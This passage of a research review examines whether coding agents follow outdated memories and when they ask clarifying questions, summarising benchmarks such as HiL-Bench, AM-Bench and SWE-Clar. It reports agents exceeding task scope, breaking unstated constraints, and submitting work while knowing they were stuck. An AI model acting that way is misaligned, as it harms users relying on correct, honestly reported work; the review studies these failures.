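| A stored claim overrides evidence in the question | 91.7% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 84.0% |
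| The assistant ignores a preference it should use | 14.7% | 22.7% | 22.3% | 20.0% |

When a memory contradicted the current evidence, the assistant followed the memory in 91.7% of cases. Selecting memories carefully reduced this only to about 85%. With no memory, the assistant followed the contradicted claims in 0% of cases.

Relevance is a poor way to filter out misleading memories because they are often about the right subject. An expired note about a customer's prices, for example, is highly relevant to a task on those prices. Stricter selection also has a drawback, since every method in the table that removed harmful memories also led the assistant to ignore more of the useful ones. With business rules, the assistant would miss some current rules in order to avoid outdated ones.

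These percentages are not reliable estimates for coding agents. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote all the answers with its reasoning mode off, and another model judged them without a human check on these tasks. A coding agent can also open files and run tests, which gives it more chances to discover that a note is wrong. But the outdated documentation files show that it may notice the conflict and follow the note anyway.

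In *Magnolia*, agents repeated errors from their stored memories, and correcting those memories fixed their later work without any change to the model. But someone first has to discover that a stored memory caused the errors.

### Rules that change or conflict over months

In the login experiment, knowing a single, current decision that was not in the code could determine whether an agent made the right choice, but there were few runs and the request led straight to the decision. Researchers have tested lessons from earlier programming work far more and found little benefit from them. Neither kind of test involved a rule that had changed over time.

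Real promises often have later changes or exceptions. Suppose a team records in March that all customers with contracts from before January keep their old prices. In June the legal department decides that customers who switch plans lose this right. In September a sales manager tells one large customer that it can switch and keep the old price. The store now has three notes from different people, and two of them conflict. An agent that retrieves only the first note will undercharge customers who switch plans, and one that retrieves only the first two will break the sales manager's promise to the large customer.

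MemoryCode is the closest of these tests in one respect, because its rules changed up to eight times. But they were arbitrary naming rules, such as which prefix to use, and they all came from a single mentor. Each change replaced the previous version, and the test did not require deciding whether the mentor had the authority to make it.

*LEDGER* (2026) proposes a memory design for coding agents. Its researchers knew of no earlier benchmark that jointly tested whether an agent's memory was correct, came from a trusted source, respected deletions and could be traced to its evidence. Their own evaluation checks the information supplied to a model and the model's answer, but it doesn't have an agent use that information to write code.

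*DreamBench-SWE* (2026) has a more thorough design, with sequences of sessions on the same code. It scores the finished work and measures whether the memory system supplies current, relevant notes and withholds outdated ones. The sessions are synthetic, however, so even good results would not show how agents handle months of partly recorded agreements at a real company.

*MemDev-Bench* (2026) uses real repository histories and builds up the memory in chronological order before each test. This makes the order of events more realistic, but tasks based on public issues and code changes, like those in SWE-bench, seldom depend on a private promise.

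A test of the price promise would have to put the three notes among months of unrelated work, ask for the clean-up without mentioning contracts, and check what each customer pays afterwards. It would also have to give the agent someone to ask, because a good memory system could show that the sales manager's promise was the latest of the three, but not whether the manager had the authority to make it.

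## Whether agents notice when they need to ask

An agent that finds the sales manager's promise in its notes could ask someone whether it still holds, but only if it notices that it doesn't know and judges that the answer is worth a person's time. Coding agents have had tools for asking questions since well before October 2026, but in most experiments they guessed instead, and they seldom asked about a limit that nobody had mentioned.

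### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of that error, and c the cost of interrupting someone. Guessing costs p × L on average and asking costs c, so asking pays when:

p × L > c

Suppose an interruption takes 15 minutes (c = 0.25 hours). An agent about to delete the old price table might have a 20% chance of being wrong about whether anyone still needs it, and correcting the invoices might take 20 hours. Guessing would then lose 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours on average, so the agent should ask. When a mistake takes 20 hours to correct, asking saves time on average if the chance of error is above 1.25%.

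Now suppose the agent is choosing a variable name. It has a 40% chance of picking one the team dislikes, but renaming takes three minutes, or 0.05 hours. Guessing therefore loses 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 hours on average. The agent should not ask, because even a guess that was certain to be wrong would take less time to fix than asking would take.

The rule assumes that the answer removes the error, but whether it does depends on who answers. The developer who requested the clean-up may have only a one in ten chance of knowing about the old contracts or finding someone who does. Asking then saves 0.4 hours on average instead of 4, which is still more than the time it takes.

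*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version. For each possible question, the agent estimates how much the answer would improve its expected result compared with acting now, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest net value and acts once no question has a positive net value. The idea comes from Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 work on statistical decisions, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people follow similar logic when deciding whether to ask.

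The cost c also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. Asking about one task takes time the person could have spent on another, while searching the code does not. But the agent can do independent work while it waits for the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds that a user may correct a mistake without being asked, which makes guessing less risky when somebody will review the work before it takes effect.

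### Judging the stakes without the context

An agent can apply this rule correctly and still fail to ask, because it has to estimate p and L itself. If it mistakes the old price table for the remains of a half-finished migration, it might put the chance of error at 2% and the loss at half an hour. The expected loss is then 0.01 hours, so it deletes the table without asking. Knowing about the promise to old customers would correct both estimates, but the agent doesn't have that information.

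A wrong build command fails at once, but nothing in the code shows what a broken contract costs.

There is some evidence that agents pay little attention to how much harm a mistake could do, even when the request contains clues about it. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system. They tested five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with approval prompts switched off.

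Signs that a mistake would spread barely reduced how often the agents acted. This is partly reasonable, because some wordings named the exact action and target, which left little to ask about even when the stakes were high. But many wordings did not, and agents hit the wrong target or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. (The abstract gives this as a share of all runs, but the introduction gives it as a share of the runs in which the agent acted.) A request to clean up a price table would not contain even these signs that a mistake would spread.

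### Ambig-SWE: recognising an incomplete task

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether coding agents can tell complete task instructions from incomplete ones. It was first posted in February 2025 and appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026. The models it tested are now old, so the scores show how agents performed then.

The researchers took the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and had GPT-4o shorten each one, keeping its technical terms but removing much of the detail, especially code and error messages. Agents then worked under three conditions:

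- **Full:** the agent got the original issue and could not ask questions.
- **Hidden:** the agent got the shortened issue and could not ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent got the shortened issue and could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, that had the original.

To test whether agents noticed the gaps, the researchers gave them either version of an issue at random, along with the option to ask. They tried three instructions. A neutral one told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, a moderate one told it to check carefully that it had everything it needed, and a strong one told it that asking was critical to success. Each cell below gives the share of complete issues on which the agent asked needlessly, then the share of shortened issues on which it failed to ask:

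| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |

With the neutral instruction, three of the six models almost never asked needlessly but failed to ask about at least 81% of the incomplete issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it solved about as many ordinary SWE-bench tasks as Claude Sonnet 4, so programming skill did not ensure that a model would ask.

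Stronger instructions to ask mostly changed how often agents asked, not how well they judged when to ask. Llama went from asking about half the time to nearly always, whether or not anything was missing. Deepseek asked less often as the instructions grew stronger. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both asked fewer unnecessary questions and missed fewer necessary ones with the strong instruction, reaching 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

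These gaps were fairly easy to notice. The researchers found that real issues flagged by reviewers as underspecified contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem than their shortened issues did. A real issue can therefore look thorough and still lack the fact that matters, as a detailed request to clean up the price table would. The count of needless questions may also be too high, because it depends on the original issues being complete, and OpenAI later found faults in many SWE-bench Verified tasks.

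When required to ask questions, every model solved significantly more of the shortened issues than it did without questions. The largest relative gain was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, Deepseek 59% and Llama 54%. Some of this gain came from information that the full issue did not contain, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked for file locations in 9% of tasks and solved 60% of those, compared with 38% of the rest.

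*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that three models differed widely in how often they asked for clarification. Each model ran 100 sessions of simulated office work with information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

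### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

In Ambig-SWE, an attentive agent could tell from the request that something was missing. In the price table example, the sign comes later, when the agent finds accounts that still use the old prices. HiL-Bench is closer to the price table example. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of its tasks.

It has 300 tasks. Half are programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and half ask the agent to write a database query in the language SQL that answers a question. The researchers call each gap a blocker, and there are 1,131 of them, of three types:

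- Missing information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of races, but nothing defines how quick.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). The program must handle part of a version number "appropriately", and there are several consistent ways to do so.
- Contradictions (22%). One requirement gives administrators a special privilege, and guidance elsewhere says they don't have it.

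Each blocker had to be realistic, have one exact answer, and prevent a correct solution until the agent had that answer. The answer could not appear anywhere the agent could look or be a common default that an experienced developer would guess. In the decision rule, p is close to 1 and L is the whole task, so any blocker is worth asking about.

Most blockers become visible only once the agent starts exploring. The researchers tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks with the option to ask questions but no way to inspect the database. It asked for clarification on 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers.

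The agent asks questions through a tool backed by a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which has a list of the blockers. If a question targets one of them, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues told every agent in its instructions that a knowledgeable person was available and that it should ask about anything it could not resolve on its own.

### Scoring the questions

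HiL-Bench scores how well agents ask questions by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real blocker, so it falls when the agent asks needless questions. Recall is the share of blockers the agent asks about, so it falls when the agent guesses instead of asking.

Suppose a task lacks four facts. The agent asks five questions, and two of them are useful, each about a different fact. Precision is 2/5 = 0.4 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. The benchmark combines them into one score, which it calls Ask-F1:

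F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.44

This kind of average stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything. An agent that asked 50 questions to find four of five blockers would have 80% recall but 8% precision, and would score 14.5%.

### What the models did

Agents worked under three conditions: with the blockers and nobody to ask, with every answer supplied in advance, and with the option to ask. Without anyone to ask, they almost always failed, because the researchers kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time in that condition. These are the results on the programming tasks. An agent passed if at least one of three runs succeeded:

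| Model | Passed with all answers supplied | Passed with the option to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 57% | 24% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 52% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 48% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 26% | 35% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 15% | 27% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 32% | 43% | 55% | 48% |

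The pass rates make the agents look worse at asking than they were, because an agent fails if it misses a single blocker. An agent that found each of four blockers 55% of the time, independently, would find all four in only about 9% of runs. Recall better reflects how often agents noticed a blocker, and all but GPT-5.5 missed roughly two thirds or more.

Recall doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so a figure for an earlier version is not a reliable guide to a later one. Newer models do not always notice more, though. Claude Opus 4.7 passed more tasks than Opus 4.6 but did not find a larger share of the blockers.

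Agents noticed more gaps in the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% there and passed 39% of tasks, compared with 91% when it had all the answers. Trinh and colleagues think this is because programming tasks resemble code the models have seen many times, so the agent fills the gap with a familiar pattern before recognising it. A database question often depends on a definition specific to the organisation, such as when a school counts as overcrowded, and a missing definition is easier to spot. If they are right, an agent may notice that it doesn't know what "active customer" means and still miss the price promise, because deleting an unused table is a familiar job.

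The tool is also stricter than a colleague would be, because it rejects broad questions and answers about only one blocker at a time. It would probably treat "Is there anything I should know before I delete the old price table?" as irrelevant, but a person who knew about the contracts would mention them. An agent on a real team might therefore learn more from the same questions, provided it asks someone who knows.

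### How the agents failed

The researchers had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. They report a typical pattern for each model family.

GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that they were missing information. In one database task, GPT-5.4 was told in its notes that the live database had no economic_resilience column. It decided that "stable economic conditions" meant that column and used it anyway. Having someone to ask made little difference to these models because they rarely saw a reason to ask.

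Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more questions, but they were often too broad. On the database tasks it averaged 6.6 questions, more than any other model, and only 36% were relevant.

Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length and sometimes recognised that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. The announcement of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", meaning runs where it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That is 9 of 20 runs on database tasks where Claude had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20. The behaviour is a real fault, since an agent that knows it is stuck should at least report it, but 20 runs are too few for a reliable rate.

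The sorting is also approximate. The model that did it gave very consistent results when rerun, but the researchers checked its agreement with human judgment only by reviewing samples.

### Silent guesses and needless questions

Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but an irrelevant question and a missed fact rarely do equal harm. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (33% against 30%) because a larger share of its questions were relevant. Claude asked 4.7 questions per task to Codex's 1.5 and found about 0.4 more of the missing facts. If each question took 15 minutes to answer, Claude's extra questions would take someone about 48 minutes per task.

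Claude's way of asking is therefore better only when a missed fact leads to more than about two hours of extra work. If each missed fact led to 20 hours of correcting invoices, the extra questions would save about 8 hours per task. A team should care mainly about recall at critical decision points and more about precision for routine choices.

People who get many needless questions may stop reading them carefully, a harm that this sum leaves out. The agent may also ask for something it could look up. In about 30% of tasks in Ambig-SWE, Deepseek and Llama asked which files to change, although they could have found this in the code. If the question a team most needs answered comes with several like these, people may overlook it.

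### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether training improves asking. They trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

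This reward includes a penalty for asking, much like c in the decision rule. If only the reward for each question counts, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a blocker is above 25%. Including the final reward lowers that threshold to about 15% in a task with four blockers.

Elfeki and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested both on 30 new tasks of each type. Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on the database tasks and 17 on the programming tasks, and pass rates rose too. Each copy also improved, though by less, on the type of task it had not trained on.

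The transfer between the two types is good evidence that the model learned something more general than facts about databases. Trinh and colleagues conclude that it learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Every task in training and testing contained several blockers, so the model could have improved by learning that something is always missing and looking for it. Testing it on tasks with nothing missing, as in Ambig-SWE, would show whether it had also learned when not to ask. There were also only 30 test tasks, so a single task changes the pass rate by more than three points.

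### Asking in Claude Code and Codex

The main HiL-Bench results come from agents that were instructed to ask questions and run in SWE-agent, a research harness. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses developers use, keeping each harness's default instructions and built-in tools for asking. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 passed 3% of tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7%.

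GPT-5.5 had done much better in the research harness, so the harness seems to matter a good deal. Trinh and colleagues found that some harnesses strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent started writing code. They allowed questions mainly during planning, which is too early to ask about gaps that appear only during the work.

The researchers then added detailed guidance on asking and a simpler tool for it. The best version raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex responded most to an instruction that it must ask or fail the task, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more when they removed its permission to skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer.

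A team can therefore get a Codex agent to ask far more often just by changing its instructions. But all these tasks had gaps, so the results do not show how many needless questions the same instruction would cause in ordinary work. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked needless questions on 36% of complete issues when encouraged to ask, and on none without encouragement.

### Newer models and unstated limits

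*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, GLM-5.3, and two versions of DeepSeek V4. It ran each model in four harnesses, including Codex, on 48 practical tasks such as setting folder permissions or writing a report from access logs. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints on what the agent may do (such as data it must not open) were either ambiguous or missing. It ran each combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

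Nobody answered the agents' questions. The researchers instead estimated what answers would have been worth by giving every run that asked the average result of the same agent on the complete task. These are the results for the complete tasks and for those with information missing:

| Missing from the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
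|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, the agents often stopped to ask, in roughly a third of runs as implied by the estimated gain of 24 points. When the constraints were missing, they finished the work as often as agents that knew everything, but broke the constraints nearly every time. Even if every question had been answered, only 9.4% of these runs would have kept to the constraints. Agents that know the constraints nearly always follow them, so these agents could have asked in at most about one run in ten.

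The price promise is a missing constraint. An agent without a goal has a reason to ask because it can't proceed, but nothing stops an agent that has a clear goal and doesn't know about a constraint.

The 0% partly reflects how the researchers built the tasks. They removed the constraints from the request, supplied tools that violated them, and still scored agents against them. If there is no sign of a rule, even a careful person might not think to ask. The versions with ambiguous constraints are a fairer test because the agent could see that some restriction existed, but not what it covered. Agents kept to the constraints in 46.6% of those runs, and answers to their questions would have raised this by only about four percentage points. In the price table example, the sign is also slight, since only a few accounts still use the old prices.

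The harness again made a large difference. Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in an average of 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. These rates are only a rough guide to coding work, since many of the tasks didn't involve programming and each run was limited to five minutes.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. Their study concerns assistants in general, but the pattern would make sense for coding agents too, since a model that reasons for longer has more chances to settle on a plausible interpretation.

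Neither HiL-Bench nor AM-Bench includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. Li and colleagues tested both, but their experiment put every agent through a clarification stage before it wrote any code, so the agents did not have to notice on their own that they needed to ask.

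## Whether agents ask useful questions and use the answers

A question helps only if it gets the missing fact and the agent then writes code that follows the answer. An agent could ask which customers keep their old prices, get a clear reply and still move the wrong accounts to new prices. In SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues tested models from autumn 2026 on both steps.

### SWE-Clar: questions before coding

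SWE-Clar has 100 tasks based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelancing website, posted by clients who had each paid at least US$4,000 in total. The agent has to build new software from a request that leaves out important requirements. In the researchers' illustration, it has to find out which cancellations qualify for a refund, a business rule it can't work out from coding skill alone.

Each task has three parts:

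1. The agent reads the supplied files and questions a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the complete requirements. The agent decides when it has asked enough.
2. The agent builds the software with no further contact. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test.
3. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, the agent answers about five questions on what the client wants. Incomplete answers earn half credit. Keeping this run separate stops the questions from giving away requirements to the agent that writes the software.

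| Model | Tasks passed | Score on requirement questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, failed a third of the tasks. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 is well within the margin of error, which is nine or ten points either way for each pass rate. It may also have had an advantage because it extracted the requirements from the original conversations and helped write the acceptance tests.

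### How much asking helped

Li and colleagues ran the two cheapest models under two further conditions, one with no client to ask and one with the complete requirements from the start:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna passed | GLM-5.3 Flash passed |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| After asking questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Luna scored 6 points with incomplete requirements and no questions, 49 when it asked questions, and 75 with all the requirements. Asking therefore closed 43 points of the 69-point gap (62.3%). For Flash, asking closed 34 points of a 66-point gap (51.5%).

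Luna failed 94 of the 100 tasks when it had nobody to ask. Asking questions reduced the failures by 43, and complete requirements would have reduced them by another 26. Luna failed the other 25 tasks even with full information, so better questions would probably not have helped with those.

Much of the drop from 75% to 49% seems to come from questions the agents never asked. Agents could ask any number of questions, but they ended the conversation when the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could work out some of the rest from the files or from partial answers.

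Agents rarely misunderstood a requirement that the client had fully explained. They gave wrong answers about 3% to 6% of these requirements and incomplete answers about another 2% to 15%.

Understanding a requirement did not always lead to correct code. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the tests for that requirement 86% to 91% of the time. In one task, Luna correctly stated that the program should report an error if a customer's history was malformed but accept an empty history. However, its code converted the input to a list before checking it. This turned one kind of malformed history into a valid empty one, so the program accepted the bad data without an error.

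An agent that can state a rule may not apply it, as with stored memories. A developer should therefore check both whether the agent's summary mentions the promise and what the program charges an old customer.

### What SWE-Clar leaves out

Agents had instructions to ask about missing details, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted. The client was also always available, and a second copy of GPT-5.6 Luna checked each of the client's replies before the agent saw it.

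The checking model sent back the client's first draft for 561 of 4,418 questions, and 53.5% of those drafts were wrong. So the client, which had access to every requirement, first drafted wrong replies to about 300 questions, or 7% of the total. After revision, about 58 of the 561 replies were still wrong. Without the check, an agent that relied on five replies would have had about a 30% chance of receiving at least one wrong one, if the errors were independent.

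The requirements also stayed fixed. Where a real client had changed their mind, Li and colleagues used the last version the client confirmed. An agent therefore never had to replace an old answer with a new one, as it would if the legal department changed the rule on old prices halfway through the work.

Finally, agents could not ask questions once they started coding. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time. This supports asking early, but about 31% came up later. The messages don't show when the freelancer started coding, so some of these later requirements may have come up before then.

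Li and colleagues also tested letting agents keep asking questions while they coded. Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26% and Flash's from 39% to 13%, and both models also scored lower on the requirement questions. The researchers suggest that the models confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The models may also have asked less carefully once they could start coding straight away.

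These results favour having an agent investigate and ask questions before it changes anything. In the price table example, the agent could find the accounts on old prices while reading the database and ask about them before writing the clean-up script. The results don't show that a team should forbid questions during the work. An agent that could ask at any time could still have asked everything first, so the problem was how these two models used that option.

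### When the agent can ask throughout a project

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lets agents ask questions while they work. Its 480 tasks come from open-source projects in 12 programming languages. The agent receives a short, vague product request and has to build the whole program. Requests average 276 tokens, compared with 6,764 for the complete specifications. The agent can ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, and the simulated user can only give prepared answers.

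Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most individual test cases (38.2%), followed by GPT-5.5 (37.2%). No model produced more than 13 programs, out of 480, that passed every case.

More information did not ensure better code. GPT-5.5 recovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements and Opus 4.8 recovered 69.6%, but Opus scored slightly higher. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues attached every available answer to the vague request in advance, as separate questions and answers. Four of the six models still did worse than when they received the complete specification as one coherent document.

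The form of the information made a large difference in another experiment on the same subset. GLM-5.1 could always get example inputs and outputs by asking. When it received them as files it could run, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, although it recovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. The files let the agent check its work immediately and fix its mistakes.

This suggests turning answers about business rules into tests where possible. A developer who confirms the price promise could give the agent one old account and the amount its next invoice should show, so that the agent can check its clean-up script against that amount. Peng and colleagues didn't test private business rules, but answers that the agent can check should have the same advantage there.

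### When the user keeps correcting the work

The user in ICAE-Bench answers questions but never looks at the code. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) simulates a more demanding user. It takes 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks, and a language model playing the user introduces each one with a brief request. The simulated user then inspects the agent's changes and reveals further requirements one at a time until it has covered them all.

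The researchers based this behaviour on real conversations with coding agents, in which the most common type of user was an "Expert Nitpicker". These users write short messages, care about exact details and keep correcting the work until they are satisfied. In one task, the user asked for an addition to a networking library and approved the general plan. It then corrected, in separate messages, how programs should create a connection, which settings they could choose and which statistics the library should report.

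| Model | Passed with all requirements at the start | Passed with requirements revealed gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The two strongest models succeeded about half as often. Costs also rose, from an average of $5.09 to $11.80 per task for Opus 4.8.

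Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failed runs. About a third of the labels were for technical mistakes, and another third were for requirements that the user had stated earlier in the same session but the agent forgot and never implemented. An agent might forget a passing remark about old contracts in the same way during a long session on billing code.

The nitpicking explains only a small part of the drop. GPT-5.5 passed 29.3% of tasks with a plainer simulated user that gave requirements when asked, compared with 25.3% with the nitpicker in the same experiment. Part of the remaining gap may come from how the simulated user retold the task. About 12% of the failure labels were for necessary requirements that the user never mentioned, which the agent can't be blamed for missing.

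In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to real conversations by turning 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions into tasks. They worked out what each user had wanted and what had prompted each follow-up message. A simulated user reads a summary of the agent's latest work and speaks only if something similar to the original trigger occurs. An agent that gets a detail right the first time therefore doesn't receive the correction that the original agent needed.

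Wu and colleagues scored the finished code and separately counted how often the user had to correct the agent. Stronger agents generally produced better code and needed fewer corrections. Counting corrections is useful to a team because two agents can produce the same result but take very different amounts of the user's time.

However, a low number of corrections is a sign of good work only if the user would have noticed the mistakes. The simulated users in both experiments know what the finished work should do, but the developer who asks for the price clean-up may not. A session that broke the contracts could then count as a success with no corrections.

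SWE-Together also excludes work that mainly depends on live services, deployments or private credentials, because the researchers couldn't reproduce it. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out the settings where a correction is most likely to come too late.

### Whether strong coders ask better questions

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, tested how well 11 agents ask about small programming problems. They took 750 problems and made three ambiguous versions of each by removing the goal, removing technical conditions or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A scripted user then answered the agent's questions. These are the results for five of the agents:

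| Agent | Missing conditions recovered | Average turn on which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.9 |
| CodeX-GPT5 | 74.8% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| Aider-GPT5 | 39.6% | 1.6 |

In their abstract, Li, Wu and Chang use GPT-5-Coder as an example of a model that codes well but often lacks the communication skills for efficient teamwork. Their results don't support that description, since GPT-5-Coder recovered the most conditions in the fewest turns. They also didn't compare each agent's coding score with its questioning score, so the experiment can't show directly whether the two skills go together.

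The three GPT-5 agents use models from the same family, yet Aider recovered less than half as many conditions as GPT5-Coder. The two probably differ much less in coding skill, so differences in the harness and its instructions may explain much of the gap.

SWE-Clar seems to suggest the opposite. Across its nine models, the pass rate and the score on requirement questions had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect. But an agent must know the requirements to pass a task, so the pass rate already depends partly on its questions. The pass rate with complete requirements is a fairer measure of coding skill alone. By that measure, Luna and Flash were only four points apart (75% and 71%), and after asking they were ten points apart (49% and 39%). With 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with models of similar coding skill differing in how well they ask.

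A team choosing an agent for work with many unwritten rules should therefore consider how the agent asks questions as well as its coding score. Li, Wu and Chang found that GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions into one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder asked about one detail, waited for the reply and only then asked about another. Three separate interruptions usually disrupt a person's work more than one message with three questions.

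The vague terms, such as the researchers' example "clean up", caused the most trouble. An agent can easily notice that a request lacks a file name, but "clean up the old price table" sounds complete. It could mean removing duplicate rows, archiving the table or moving every customer off it, and only the last breaks the contracts.

### When more questions stop helping

Peng and colleagues varied how many questions GLM-5.1 could ask about the 50 smaller projects:

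| Maximum questions | Hidden requirements recovered | Test cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57.9% | 22.9% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 37.4% |
| 24 | 71.4% | 34.4% |

Going from 8 to 16 questions helped a great deal, but going to 24 brought in more requirements without improving the code. The code's score fell by three points, though this may be chance, since the test covered one model and 50 projects. The share of questions that matched none of the prepared answers also rose, from 27.7% to 31.9%.

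Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, found a similar limit on a more precise kind of task. They used 189 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check formal statements. The goal was to state exactly what a small program may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned a simulated developer and wrote a clearer description of the problem, and then another model, or Sonnet 4.6 itself, translated the description into Lean. These are the shares of correct specifications:

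| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |

Raising the limit from three questions to ten never improved the overall result. Sonnet usually stopped before reaching ten, asking about seven questions on average, compared with 2.6 under the lower limit. None of the changes from the baseline was statistically significant, although the gain with GPT-5.6 came close. The apparent losses are therefore only weak evidence that questions do harm, but there is no sign that the roughly four extra questions were worth a developer's time.

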